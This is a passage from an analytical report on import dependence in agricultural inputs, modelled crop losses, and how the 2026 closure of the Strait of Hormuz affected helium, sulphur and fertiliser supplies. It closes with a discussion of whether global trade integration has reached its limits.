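Much of this trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz, whose closure in 2026 pushed up fertiliser prices. The urea figure is uncertain. The World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* (2026) puts the whole Middle East at nearly a quarter of world exports. Part of the gap may be due to Iran, whose official figures show almost no urea exports, although the fertiliser industry's association believes the country is the Gulf's largest exporter.

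Sandström, Huan-Niemi and colleagues (2024), in *Dependency on imported agricultural inputs*, calculated how much of the world's use of each input comes from net imports:

| Input | 1991–93 | 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertiliser | 19% | 24% |
| Phosphorus fertiliser | 30% | 30% |
| Potassium fertiliser | 72% | 80% |
| Pesticides | 18% | 41% |
| Oilseed feeds, such as soya meal | 29% | 51% |
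| Other feed crops | 12% | 15% |

Over the same period, countries that import more than half of their fertilisers and pesticides went from growing 7% of the world's crops to growing 31%.

The table leaves out trade in gas, which makes nitrogen look like the safest of the three nutrients. Urea from an Indian factory counts as Indian even if the factory runs on gas from Qatar. Pakistan, Bangladesh and Türkiye also make fertiliser from imported gas. A country with coal and the right factories can use coal instead, as China does for 70–80% of its ammonia. Potash is more concentrated, with five countries producing 84% of the world's supply, and a country without deposits can't manufacture it.

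### Sprays, seed, feed and machines

A pesticide is an active ingredient, the chemical that kills the weed, insect or fungus, mixed with solvents and other additives. Many countries mix their own pesticides but import the active ingredients from a few producers, especially China and India, so they can look more self-sufficient than they are.

Most maize farmers in rich countries buy new hybrid seed every year. Breeders make it by crossing two inbred lines, and the plants yield very well. If a farmer plants grain saved from them, the next crop is uneven and yields less. Wheat farmers are less dependent on seed companies, because wheat mostly pollinates itself and saved seed grows into plants like its parents.

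Livestock farmers need small amounts of specialised feed additives. Chickens and pigs fed on maize and soya grow poorly without added vitamins and amino acids such as methionine and lysine. China makes most of the world's lysine and several of the vitamins. When a fire damaged a BASF plant in Germany in July 2024, the company suspended deliveries of some vitamin A and E products, and prices rose sharply. Like the gases used in chipmaking, these additives cost very little compared with the products they help make.

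Diesel has many suppliers and sizeable stocks. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that farming used oil products equivalent to about 111 million tonnes of oil in 2018. It puts above-ground diesel stocks at 147 million tonnes, enough to run the world's farms for about 16 months if nobody else used any.

Modern tractors and harvesters also contain many of the older kinds of chip that carmakers ran short of in 2021. A chip shortage delays new machines but doesn't stop existing ones. Losing satellite positioning, which steers tractors and controls where they drop seed, affects existing machines immediately. In May 2024, a solar storm disrupted positioning during the North American planting season, and some farmers stopped work until the signals returned. Most could have steered by hand, though less accurately.

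### Why the first cut costs little

A crop short of nitrogen puts almost all the fertiliser it gets into growth. Once it has enough, water, sunlight or another nutrient limits the yield, and rain washes much of the extra nitrogen away. Agronomists often describe this with a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. With invented but realistic numbers, the yield in tonnes per hectare might be

y = 4 + 0.05N − 0.000125N²

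where N is the nitrogen applied in kilograms per hectare.

| Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Cut | Yield (t/ha) | Yield lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | None | 9.0 | None |
| 150 | 25% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 7.8 | 14% |
| 50 | 75% | 6.2 | 31% |
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 | 56% |

Farmers stop adding nitrogen when another kilogram costs more than the extra grain it produces is worth. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain, the most profitable rate on this curve is 180 kg. If the price of nitrogen doubles, that rate falls to 160 kg, and the yield drops by less than 2%.

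This probably helps explain why world average yields didn't fall after the fertiliser price spike of 2022, although high grain prices also encouraged farmers to keep buying. But on this curve, a farmer who uses only 20 kg would lose 19% of the harvest by giving it up. Many African fields respond less to nitrogen than the curve implies, because their soils are acidic or lack other nutrients.

Phosphorus runs down more slowly than nitrogen. It binds to soil particles, so fields that for decades received more phosphorus than their crops removed hold a reserve. Farmers with such fields can skip phosphorus for a season, and often for several years, with little effect on yields. Yields may fall later if the deficit continues. *Nutrient asymmetry challenges the sustainability of Ukrainian agriculture* finds persistent phosphorus and potassium deficits in wartime Ukraine and warns of long-term declines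 in wheat and maize productivity.

Poor importing countries tend to cut fertiliser use first because their farmers have less cash and their governments have less to spend on subsidies. IFPRI cites an African summit declaration that fertiliser use on the continent fell by 25% in 2022. Abay, Chamberlin and colleagues found in *Fertilizer, soil health, and economic shocks* that the price shock of 2020–22 had only a modest effect on world demand but a much larger one on small farms. Phone surveys in six African countries showed farmers spreading less fertiliser or using it on less land. Some, especially the poorest, stopped using it, and others sold assets or borrowed to buy it. Fertiliser prices in Kenya rose faster when world prices rose than they fell when world prices fell.

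The time of year also matters, because a two-month interruption in fertiliser supply could reduce one region's harvest and barely affect another's. Farmers in southern Africa buy most of their fertiliser between August and November, while West African farmers apply it between May and September, according to *How will fertilizer disruptions affect crop production, food availability by region?* (Button, 2026).

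### Models of a larger failure

*Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* (Ahvo, Heino and colleagues, 2023) modelled cuts of 25%, 50% and 75% in fertilisers, pesticides and machinery. The study divided the world's farmland into squares about 10 km across and grouped them by climate. To predict each square's yield after a cut, a machine-learning model used data from squares in the same group that already used fewer inputs.

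Halving all inputs reduced world maize production by about 26% and wheat by about 20%. A 75% cut reduced maize by nearly 40%. The cut in fertiliser caused most of the losses, which were largest in intensively farmed regions. Germany lost 48% of its wheat and the United States 34% of its maize, while Australia lost only 1% of its wheat.

These results conflict with the idea that the first cut in inputs does little harm. World wheat production fell by 15% when inputs fell by a quarter, but by only another five percentage points when they fell by half. This may be due to the method, which compares different places rather than the same field before and after a cut. Farms that use 25% less fertiliser may also have worse seed or less training, and the whole difference in yield would be counted as an effect of inputs. The data are also coarse, with only 30 different nitrogen rates in one group of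 28,000 wheat squares. A curve from field trials is probably a better guide to the effect of small cuts. The model is more useful for showing which regions are most exposed.

Sri Lanka came close to running a real experiment in 2021, when its government banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides for about half a year. Abay and colleagues report that rice production fell by 30% between 2021 and 2022.

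Moersdorf and colleagues considered a much worse disaster, in which a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, cyberattacks or an extreme pandemic shuts down electricity grids worldwide. They fitted a statistical model to current yields and then removed the inputs in two stages. In the first year, farmers still have fuel, but they have only about 12% of their usual nitrogen fertiliser and a similar fraction of their pesticides, and they cannot run electric irrigation pumps. After that, they have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides.

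| Crop | Yield lost in the first year | Yield lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |

Parts of central Europe lose up to 75% of their yield. Soya does well at first because it takes nitrogen from the air, but its yield falls when the machines stop.

Ahvo and colleagues assumed no adaptation, so farmers in their study can't switch crops or move fertiliser to where it would do the most good. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed a great deal of adaptation, with people eating mostly plants, slaughtering most livestock, keeping enough cattle to work the fields, and making the ploughs and carts. Their model also leaves out disruption to seed supply, which would hit hybrid maize hardest. They think the true losses would probably be larger, and earlier research had suggested a 60% fall.

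*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, applied the later-stage losses to world trade in these four crops. It estimated that most countries would lose 25–50% of their food imports. The calculation assumes that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yields, which seems optimistic. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes, eats 60 and exports 40. If it loses 30% of its harvest and still eats 60, it can export only 10, a fall of 75%.

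Krishi Jagran's *How fertiliser disruptions could drive up global food prices by 13%* describes a less extreme case, modelled by the OECD and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In the model, a one-year disruption to fertiliser supplies raised food prices by 6%, and a two-year disruption by 13%. Those increases would be hard on poor households, but they are far from a collapse in food production.

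### Insurance against a bad harvest

Trade in food also protects people from hunger. In *The largest crop production shocks*, Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) identified the worst harvest in each of 197 countries between 1961 and 2023, measured in calories against the country's trend. On average, these harvests were 29% below trend. Zimbabwe's was 70% below trend during the drought of 1992, when large grain imports helped prevent a famine across southern Africa.

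World production has fallen more than 5% below trend only once in those 63 years. That was in 1988, when drought cut the harvest by 29% in the United States, which grew about a fifth of the world's crop calories. In most years, good harvests in some countries offset bad ones elsewhere. If *n* countries of equal size each have harvests that typically vary by a percentage *s*, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, their combined harvest varies by

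s · √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With 25 countries and an *s* of 15%, the combined harvest varies by 3% if the countries' harvests are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.2, it varies by about 7%, and adding more countries barely reduces that.

Trade in inputs can raise the correlation between countries' harvests. If 25 countries buy fertiliser from the same region and lose that supply, all their harvests fall in the same year or two, when they most need to buy grain from one another. A country that grows all its own wheat with imported fertiliser shares this risk, even though it looks self-sufficient in food.

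So far, the insurance has mattered more. Drought and other bad weather caused most of the worst national harvests, and no failure of input supplies has produced a world shortfall as large as the one in 1988. But these records include no prolonged worldwide loss of fertiliser, so they are of little use for estimating how bad one would be.

Kiparisov and Folberth (2026), in *Quantifying global and regional food crises through cascade modeling of supply fragmentation*, modelled both kinds of dependence together. When they cut trade in gas, then fertiliser, then crops, regional losses of crop supplies ranged from zero to 70%. The Gulf, a major fertiliser exporter, depended almost entirely on imported crops. The EU was most vulnerable to losing gas, and Latin America to losing nitrogen fertiliser. Countries generally did better in alliances that kept trading than alone. *Cascading disruptions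 in natural gas, fertilizers, and crops*, a summary of related work by IICA, an inter-American farming institute, estimates that the world would lose up to 22% of the calories it consumes if all trade stopped.

The two main buffers are food stocks and animal feed. Estimates of world food stocks range from four months' consumption to just under a year's, but half of humanity lives in countries with less than three months' worth. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate that only 55% of crop calories go directly to people, so governments could make up for a large shortfall by diverting grain from livestock.

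The insurance also depends on exporters continuing to sell. By early June 2022, 34 countries had restricted exports of food or fertiliser, close to the 36 that did so in the food crisis of 2008–12, according to *Bilateral Trade Welfare Impacts of India's Export Ban of Non-Basmati Rice*. Wheat prices might have risen further that year without the agreement that let Ukraine ship grain through the Black Sea, and without good harvests elsewhere.

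## What chips, rockets and farms share: the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Farmers, chipmakers and rocket companies sell to different customers but buy some of the same materials and parts. At least two of the three industries need each of these inputs:

| Input | Chipmaking | Rockets | Farming | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Cools wafers, reveals leaks | Pressurises tanks, clears fuel lines | Almost no use | Nothing affordable for most fab uses; some rockets can pressurise tanks with their own propellant |
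| Sulphur | Acid for cleaning wafers | Little direct use | Acid for phosphate fertiliser | Acid from metal smelters or pyrite, in limited amounts |
| Natural gas | Electricity, especially in Taiwan | Methane fuel | Ammonia for nitrogen fertiliser | Coal, for ammonia and electricity, where the plants exist |
| Rare earths | Magnets in production machines | Magnets in motors | Magnets in the motors of tractors and planters | Weaker magnets, after a redesign |
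| Control chips | Run the production machines | Run engines and guidance | Run tractors and sprayers | Another chip, after a redesign and testing |

Rare earths and control chips mostly come from outside the Middle East. China processes 91% of the world's rare earths, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026), so the main risk to the rare-earth supply is a decision by the Chinese government.

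The same Persian Gulf gas fields supply much of the world's helium, sulphur and natural gas. Companies remove sulphur when they clean the gas and separate helium when they chill it for shipping. They also sell gas to nearby makers of ammonia and urea. Most of these exports leave through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. A country that bought helium, sulphur and urea from three different companies could therefore lose all three at once if the strait closed, a risk that is easy to miss when counting the suppliers of each input separately.

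### A strait mostly closed since February

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and commercial shipping through the strait nearly stopped. Iran also struck Ras Laffan, the complex that produces Qatar's liquefied gas and helium. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that the state company QatarEnergy halted production there and declared force majeure on 2 March, meaning that events beyond its control kept it from honouring its contracts. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reports that Iran also attacked Qatar's gas export facility in mid-March.

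The closure has not been continuous. The Business Times' *Why restoring normal traffic through Hormuz won't be easy* (2026) describes a fragile ceasefire that began on 8 April but did not fully end the fighting. In mid-June, the two sides agreed on a framework for reopening the strait. Shippers told Okasaka, Lerh and colleagues that confidence could take weeks to return (*Shippers remain cautious on Hormuz strait transit*, 2026), but Saudi, Qatari and Emirati cargoes were moving again within days, according to World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026).

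Fighting resumed by early July. In mid-August, after attacks on two more ships, traffic had nearly stopped and the United States said it could blockade Iran indefinitely (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*).

The strait was still almost shut in early December. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) cites a Joint Maritime Information Center count that put traffic at 6% of the pre-war average of 138 ships a day, or about eight ships. *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026), from the tracking site hormuz.now, counted 3.1 commercial ships a day in late October, compared with 84.8 before the war. The two counts use different baselines, and both miss ships that switch off their transponders. Actual traffic is therefore probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be many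 times higher to approach normal.

### A helium shortage that didn't stop the fabs

Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, a third of the world's output (Aris 2026, *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*). The shutdown therefore removed about 5 million cubic metres a month from supply.

Helium is hard to stockpile. Suppliers ship it as a liquid at about −269°C, and it slowly boils away even in a well-insulated container. Underground caverns can store much larger amounts as a gas, but the US government finished selling its helium reserve to the gas company Messer in 2024. Fabs also have few alternatives. A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) estimates that neon could do the same cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much.

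Early forecasts were alarming. EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* gave the shortest deadline, and Chan expected shortages to start causing problems in a few weeks. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth was less precise about timing. "There is a tsunami coming, but it's still a thousand miles offshore," he said in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*.

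Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Rare gases include neon and argon as well as helium, so the share for helium alone may differ. Taiwan's dependence on Qatar grew despite a shortage of helium and neon in 2022 caused by the invasion of Ukraine. South Korea responded to that shortage by looking for more suppliers, according to EMSNow.

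Asian chipmakers switched to American helium. By mid-July, the United States was the largest supplier of noble gases, including helium, to each of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) reports in *Helium prices have tripled since the US–Iran conflict began* that American helium exports have risen by 70% since the war started, and that some suppliers are drawing on gas stored in caverns. If those stocks account for much of the increase, the United States can't keep exporting at this rate indefinitely.

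Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China banned them on 10 July. China's ban probably took little gas off the world market, because the country imports more than 85% of its helium, according to Trivium China's *China bans helium exports to protect domestic supply* (2026). The commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), gave that dependence as the reason for the ban and said it would adjust the policy as supply and demand changed. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported in June that China had begun planning a helium reserve.

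Helium buyers paid more and sometimes got less than they wanted. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30% from July. Balestrieri (2026) writes in *The Pentagon Just Got Handed a Helium Warning* that by October spot prices had tripled and suppliers were rationing helium to laboratories and chipmakers. Polar Semiconductor, which runs a chip factory in Minnesota, said one of its three suppliers had limited how much the company could buy.

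Even so, world chip output does not appear to have fallen because of helium. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption up to the end of July. In November, a chemistry professor who studies the subject told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant. These reports could easily miss a few weeks of reduced output at a small fab, but not a prolonged stoppage at TSMC or Samsung.

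Sales figures are much weaker evidence, because revenue can grow even when the number of chips sold falls. Chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.1% from the second (Chen 2026, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*). That is about 2.6 times the average quarter in 2025. Fabs can't have expanded nearly that fast, so most of the increase must reflect higher prices and a shift towards more expensive chips.

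Chipmakers could keep going partly because they can pay more for helium than many other users. Suppose they normally use a quarter of the world's helium, and a third of the supply disappears. If they keep buying their usual amount, other users are left with about 42% of the original supply instead of 75%, so their share falls by 44%. The actual cut was smaller because of helium stored in caverns and a partial restart in Qatar. Balloon sellers can close for a season, laboratories can postpone experiments, and hospitals can install scanners that recycle helium.

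This kind of adjustment requires some users to be able to give up their supply to others. Advanced photoresist has no use outside chipmaking, so losing a third of the supply would reduce chip production once stocks ran out. The helium shortage is therefore weak evidence of how the industry would cope with losing one of its more specialised inputs.

Rocket companies can outbid most helium users too. If a launch used 500,000 cubic feet of helium at $1,000 per thousand cubic feet, a price within the range Cailian Press reports for October, the helium would cost $500,000. That is less than 1% of the price of a $70 million launch. Commercial launches are adding to Chinese demand for helium, according to *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026). There are no prominent reports of the shortage delaying a launch, although companies don't always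 explain their delays.

### Nitrogen recovered before phosphate

The closure blocked about 21 million tonnes of yearly export capacity for urea and about 4 million tonnes for DAP, a phosphate fertiliser, according to *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* (Arita, Wang and Glauber, 2026). The paper puts the blocked urea at about 40% of world trade. Because much of the world's urea is not exported, the same amount was only about 11% of global production, which is roughly 190 million tonnes a year.

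The loss also accumulated gradually. By mid-September, after six and a half months of disruption in the strait, it could have reached at most about 11 million tonnes of urea exports. The actual loss was smaller because some ships got out during the summer reopening.

Prices still rose steeply. By April, urea cost about twice as much as before the war and DAP about 35% more. Arita and colleagues explain that producers elsewhere had almost no spare capacity. New ammonia plants take three to five years to build, and existing ones already run at 85–95% of capacity when prices are high.

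Export restrictions made the shortage worse. China, Russia, Egypt and Indonesia supplied 47% of nitrogen and phosphate exports from outside the Gulf in 2020–21, and all four have restricted exports in some form since. China cut its urea exports from 5–6 million tonnes in 2021 to 0.26 million in 2024, then let them recover to 5.8 million in 2025. Reuters' *China temporarily bans helium exports as US Iran tensions flare again* (2026) lists fertilisers and sulphuric acid among the exports China curbed before it restricted helium.

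The restrictions had different causes, and not all of them got tighter. Egypt diverts gas from fertiliser plants to power stations in summer, when demand for electricity peaks. In April, Russia raised its fertiliser export quota to 20 million tonnes for June to November, from 18.7 million for the previous six months.

Arita and colleagues used a model of the world fertiliser market to estimate how much these policies matter. Their baseline kept the export restrictions of 2024, when China exported almost no urea.

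| Policy change | Effect on urea exports | Effect on urea price |
|---|---|---|
| Relax existing restrictions | 6.1 million tonnes more | Falls below its pre-crisis level by early 2027 |
| Tighten them slightly | 1 million tonnes less | $29 a tonne higher |
| Tighten them severely | 3.5 million tonnes less | $134 a tonne higher |
| Subsidise farmers in South America and Southeast Asia | No direct change | Up to $55 a tonne higher |

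A severe tightening would remove only 7% of world urea trade, but it would raise the price considerably because neither supply nor demand adjusts much in the short run. India, which buys almost 20% of world urea imports, fixes the price its farmers pay, and Pakistan also shields its farmers from price increases, so farmers in both countries have little reason to use less urea when the world price rises. Most of the adjustment falls on unsubsidised importers, including Brazil and much of Southeast Asia.

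By 18 September, nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels, according to IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026). Phosphate was still scarce and expensive because its makers were short of the sulphur they use to make acid.

Lower demand probably explains part of the fall in nitrogen prices. On the illustrative yield curve used earlier, doubling the nitrogen price reduces the most profitable application rate by 11%. If farmers everywhere cut back by that much, it would offset about 21 million tonnes of lost urea. Farmers don't respond so uniformly, particularly in India, and the end of the northern planting season would have lowered demand anyway. IFPRI warned that seasonal buying could push prices up again.

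Sulphur is harder to replace than urea because it is mostly a by-product. A refinery outside the Gulf won't process more oil just to sell the sulphur in it, since the sulphur is worth far less than the fuel. Before the war, the Gulf also supplied a larger share of the world's sulphur exports than of its urea exports. Phosphate plants in Morocco and China therefore ran short of sulphur, even though their phosphate rock never passes through the strait.

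The evidence on which farmers used less fertiliser is still thin. If African smallholders cut back as they did in the price shock of 2020–22, some of the market's apparent resilience came from poor farmers who could no longer afford fertiliser. Their reduced buying would help lower the world price, and their smaller harvests would barely affect world totals.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Several specific forecasts from the first months of the war can now be checked. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* made one of the gloomier ones about helium supply.

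| Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| EMSNow: a "two-week clock" for the chip supply chain | Rationing and higher prices, but no known closures by November |
| TSMC: no significant impact from the loss of Qatari helium | Apparently correct |
| Trivium China: no major helium exporter except possibly Russia can quickly raise output | Russia restricted exports; American exports rose by a reported 70%, partly from stocks |
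| Arita and colleagues: trade through the strait back to about half of normal by August | Near standstill in mid-August; visible traffic at 6% in early December |
| Arita and colleagues: urea prices above pre-war levels through the end of 2026 | Returning to pre-war levels by September |
| Arita and Glauber, in an earlier post: limited effects on grain markets | Apparently correct for 2026 |

The early helium forecasts were right about a shortage but mostly wrong about how quickly it would hurt production. When helium is short, buyers find new suppliers, bid gas away from less urgent uses and stop wasting it. Comparing the lost share of supply with the number of weeks that stocks will last leaves out these responses. TSMC and SK Hynix had the best information about their own stocks, and SK Hynix said there was "almost no chance" that it would be affected. But both companies also had good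 reason to reassure customers and investors, so their statements deserved some scepticism at the time.

The strait stayed shut for longer than the urea forecast assumed, which should have made prices higher than predicted, but nitrogen prices fell sooner than expected. Either buyers cut back more than the model allowed, or other exporters sold more than its cautious baseline. The second explanation is plausible, because the baseline used China's 2024 exports and so left out a recovery of more than 5 million tonnes in 2025. A single seasonal low isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

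### What could still appear in 2027

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reportedly forecast the second-largest cereal harvest on record for 2026. The forecast is reassuring about food supplies this winter, but it is only an early test of the fertiliser shock. Many northern farmers had at least some of their fertiliser before the war began on 28 February, and good weather can hide a modest shortage of nutrients.

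The southern hemisphere's harvests in 2027 will be more informative. In the model by Arita and colleagues, the price of DAP, a phosphate fertiliser, peaks in October 2026, in the middle of southern Africa's main buying season for fertiliser. Brazilian farmers plant soya around then, and soya needs plenty of phosphate but little nitrogen.

Phosphorus shortages can take even longer to affect yields where the soil holds a reserve. Where the soil is already poor, as in much of Africa, yields could fall in the first harvest of 2027. Some poor countries could therefore suffer serious losses that year even if the world harvest is good.

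Helium supplies won't recover as soon as the strait reopens. Trivium China reports that the attacks damaged equipment responsible for about 14% of Qatar's helium, or nearly 5% of the world's supply. Cailian Press reports that some production has restarted, but that Qatar says Ras Laffan will need at least three years to recover fully. The containers that carry liquid helium also have to return to Qatar, and refilling and delivering them could take months.

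Until then, Asian chipmakers will be more exposed to supply disruptions in the United States. Wyoming produces about a fifth of the world's helium, and much of the American supply comes from a single plant there. An accident at that plant would now do far more damage than it would have in 2025. A company called Blue Spruce plans to add capacity, but its processing plant would also be in Wyoming.

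An early reopening looks unlikely. On 24 November, Iran ordered the strait shut further while Qatar was trying to revive peace talks (Euronews, *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks*, 2026). On 4 December, UANI, an American group that campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme, reported that Iranian attacks on shipping and a US blockade were continuing (*Iran Shipping Update*, 2026).

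## Is the world running out of room for further integration?

Buyers got through the closure of the Strait of Hormuz largely by turning to other sellers, in a market that already covers almost the whole world. That reach is also the basis of a pessimistic argument about growth:

1. Productivity rose as more people and firms joined one market.
2. Most of those who could join have now joined.
3. In the most advanced tasks, one supplier already serves the whole world.
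4. There is no second world to connect.
5. So this source of growth is nearly spent.

No single author seems to make the whole argument. The closest is probably *Nine Reasons Why Globalization Can’t Be Permanent* (2018), on the blog Our Finite World, which points out that "one obvious source of growth" disappears once the world economy includes every nation. However, the post is mainly about cheap energy. Resilience's *The Dynamics of Complex Civilisations* claims that very few people remain unconnected.

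The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in *Creative Forces*, a 1993 essay in Reason, that the gains from integration eventually diminish. In *Has globalization peaked?* (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that wages in different countries had already converged enough to limit future gains from trade. Neither concluded that growth from integration was nearly over. Mokyr was describing an imaginary world with a single government, and Cowen was forecasting trade as a share of GDP over the next 20 years.

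### Trade since 2008

World trade rose from 13.7% of world GDP in 1970 to 29.7% in 2018, and close to 80% of that rise came between 1986 and 2008 (Antràs, *De-Globalisation?*, 2020). The ratio fell in the financial crisis, recovered, and has not risen much since. The OECD's figure for 2024 is about 31%.

Antràs thinks a slowdown was inevitable, because the share of output that crosses borders can't keep growing forever. The ratio of trade to GDP grew by a factor of 1.72 between 1986 and 2008, and two more periods like that would take it to 88%. Double counting allows Singapore's trade to exceed its GDP, but such a high ratio is hard to imagine for the whole world. Still, a slowdown is weak evidence that trade is near a limit, since growth could slow long before trade reaches one.

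The overall ratio also hides several different trends. The *DHL Global Connectedness Report 2026* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) tracks cross-border flows of trade, investment, information and people.

| Measure | Trend | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All trade as a share of world GDP | Close to its record | Altman and Bastian |
| Goods trade as a share of world GDP | Down since 2008, but stable without China | Altman and Bastian |
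| Services trade as a share of world GDP | Still rising | Altman and Bastian |
| Share of trade in chains that cross at least two borders | Rose fast until 2008, then flat or slightly down to 2015 | Antràs |
| Multinationals' foreign subsidiaries as a share of world output | Down in the decade to 2016, but above the 2003 level | Antràs |

Trade has recently grown faster than output again. Trade in goods and services rose by about 4.7% in 2025, while world GDP rose by 2.9%, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026). The Associated Press's *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026) reports that the WTO has doubled its forecast for growth in goods trade in 2026, despite the war in the Gulf.

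Much of this growth comes from the boom in AI investment. Semiconductors, servers and other goods for AI accounted for 47% of the growth in goods trade in the first half of 2026, and trade in them was 67% higher than a year earlier. Those figures are probably in dollars, so they include the steep rise in chip prices. Goods trade as a whole grew by only 3.5%, apparently by volume. If all three figures were measured the same way, AI goods would make up just 2.5% of goods trade, which is much too low. The boom has therefore added less to the physical volume of trade than the 67% suggests.

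NYU Stern's *Globalization Holds Firm at a Record Level* (2026) forecasts that goods trade will grow by an average of 2.6% a year through 2029, which would roughly keep pace with world output.

The formula for the gains from trade gives a rough estimate of what the world lost when the ratio of trade to GDP stopped rising. If that ratio stands in for the imported share of spending, the home share fell from about 83% in 1986 to 70% in 2008. This raised world income by about 3% over 22 years, or 0.15% a year, if the trade elasticity is 5, and by about 18%, or 0.7% a year, if it is 1. The end of rapid integration could therefore have reduced income growth by a barely noticeable amount or by quite a lot. The formula also leaves out any gains from firms learning from one another.

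### An entry that can happen only once

Before 2008, a huge number of people joined the world market at about the same time. Antràs lists twelve countries that were socialist in 1990 and have since become deeply involved in global supply chains. Together they had 43.5% of the world's population. China had 21.5% and India 16.5%, while the eight Eastern European countries on the list had only about 2%. Calling India socialist is debatable, but it began to open its economy in 1991. Without India and Bangladesh, the total would be 25%.

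David Skilling, an economic adviser, estimates that the number of workers engaged in the international economy rose from about 600 million in 1990 to 1.4 billion in 2008. China accounted for 95 million of these workers in 1990 and 340 million in 2008. Skilling calls the estimate a rough proxy, because he scaled each country's or region's labour supply by its export share. If a Chinese factory switched from foreign customers to Chinese ones, his total would fall even though the factory's workers were doing the same jobs.

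The estimate shows why the pace couldn't last. Another increase in the same proportion would bring the total to about 3.3 billion, nearly all of the world's labour force of about 3.5 billion. But the estimate also suggests that fewer than half of the world's workers had joined by 2008.

The newcomers mattered partly because they were cheap to employ. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *Commenting on Martin Wolf*, attributes much of the boom to the gap in productivity and wages between rich and poor countries. Antràs gives a simple condition for when a firm in a rich country can save money by moving a stage of production abroad:

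z · w* · c · τ · t < w

Here w is the home wage, w* is the foreign wage, and z is the number of foreign workers it takes to do one home worker's job. The other three terms are the extra costs of communication (c), shipping (τ) and tariffs (t).

Suppose z is 1.5, communication adds 20% to the cost, and shipping and tariffs add 10% each. If the foreign wage is 20% of the home wage, the work costs 44% as much abroad as at home. If the foreign wage rises to 50% of the home wage, the work costs 9% more abroad, and the firm has no reason to move it. Cowen worries that wage convergence will have this effect. But wages usually rise because workers become more productive, which lowers z. If z falls to 1 while the foreign wage rises to 50% of the home wage, moving the work still saves 27%.

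A lot of trade has little to do with cheap labour. The Dutch company ASML buys mirrors from Zeiss in Germany, where wages are also high, because no other company can make them. Wage convergence weakens one reason to trade but leaves this kind of specialisation intact.

### Connected, but loosely

Whether most people have joined the global economy depends on the definition. The *Tipping Point* excerpt published by Resilience counts anyone who has used money, seen a moving image or wanted something from a factory, which includes nearly everybody. But that definition also includes a farmer who owns a phone and sells maize to her neighbours, and she adds very little to the market for specialised machinery.

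Altman and Bastian use a much stricter test, an index that would be 0% if nothing crossed borders and 100% if borders and distance made no difference. The index reached a record 25% in 2022 and has stayed near that level. They conclude that countries could expand their international flows considerably if governments removed policy constraints.

However, the other 75% greatly overstates the room for useful integration. If borders and distance made no difference, a country that produced a quarter of the world's output would buy about three-quarters of what it used from abroad. The United States produces roughly that much but spends only about eight cents of each dollar on imports. Governments could remove some of the barriers behind this gap, but they can't do much about distance, and few people would import things like haircuts or gravel under any policy.

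The index also depends on where borders are. If the European Union became a single country, trade between Germany and Poland would become domestic, and measured integration would fall even if no factory changed suppliers. Similarly, China ranks 177th of 180 countries for international flows relative to domestic activity, mostly because its home market is so large.

Services probably offer the most room. They make up roughly two-thirds of world output, but trade in them was worth $9.56 trillion in 2025, little more than a quarter of all trade. Services trade has so far grown faster than output, although Cowen expected trade to fall as a share of GDP as services became a larger part of the economy, because they are harder to trade than goods. Jiao (2026) reported in *世贸组织上调2026年全球货物贸易增长预期*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the WTO expects services trade to grow by only 3.3% in 2026,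 because the war has disrupted transport and travel, and by 6.4% in 2027.

Antràs suggests that online platforms and machine translation could help small firms, and firms in countries with poor roads and ports, sell services abroad. Professional licences may be a tougher obstacle. An accountant in India can do a German company's books, but she may lack the German licence needed to sign them.

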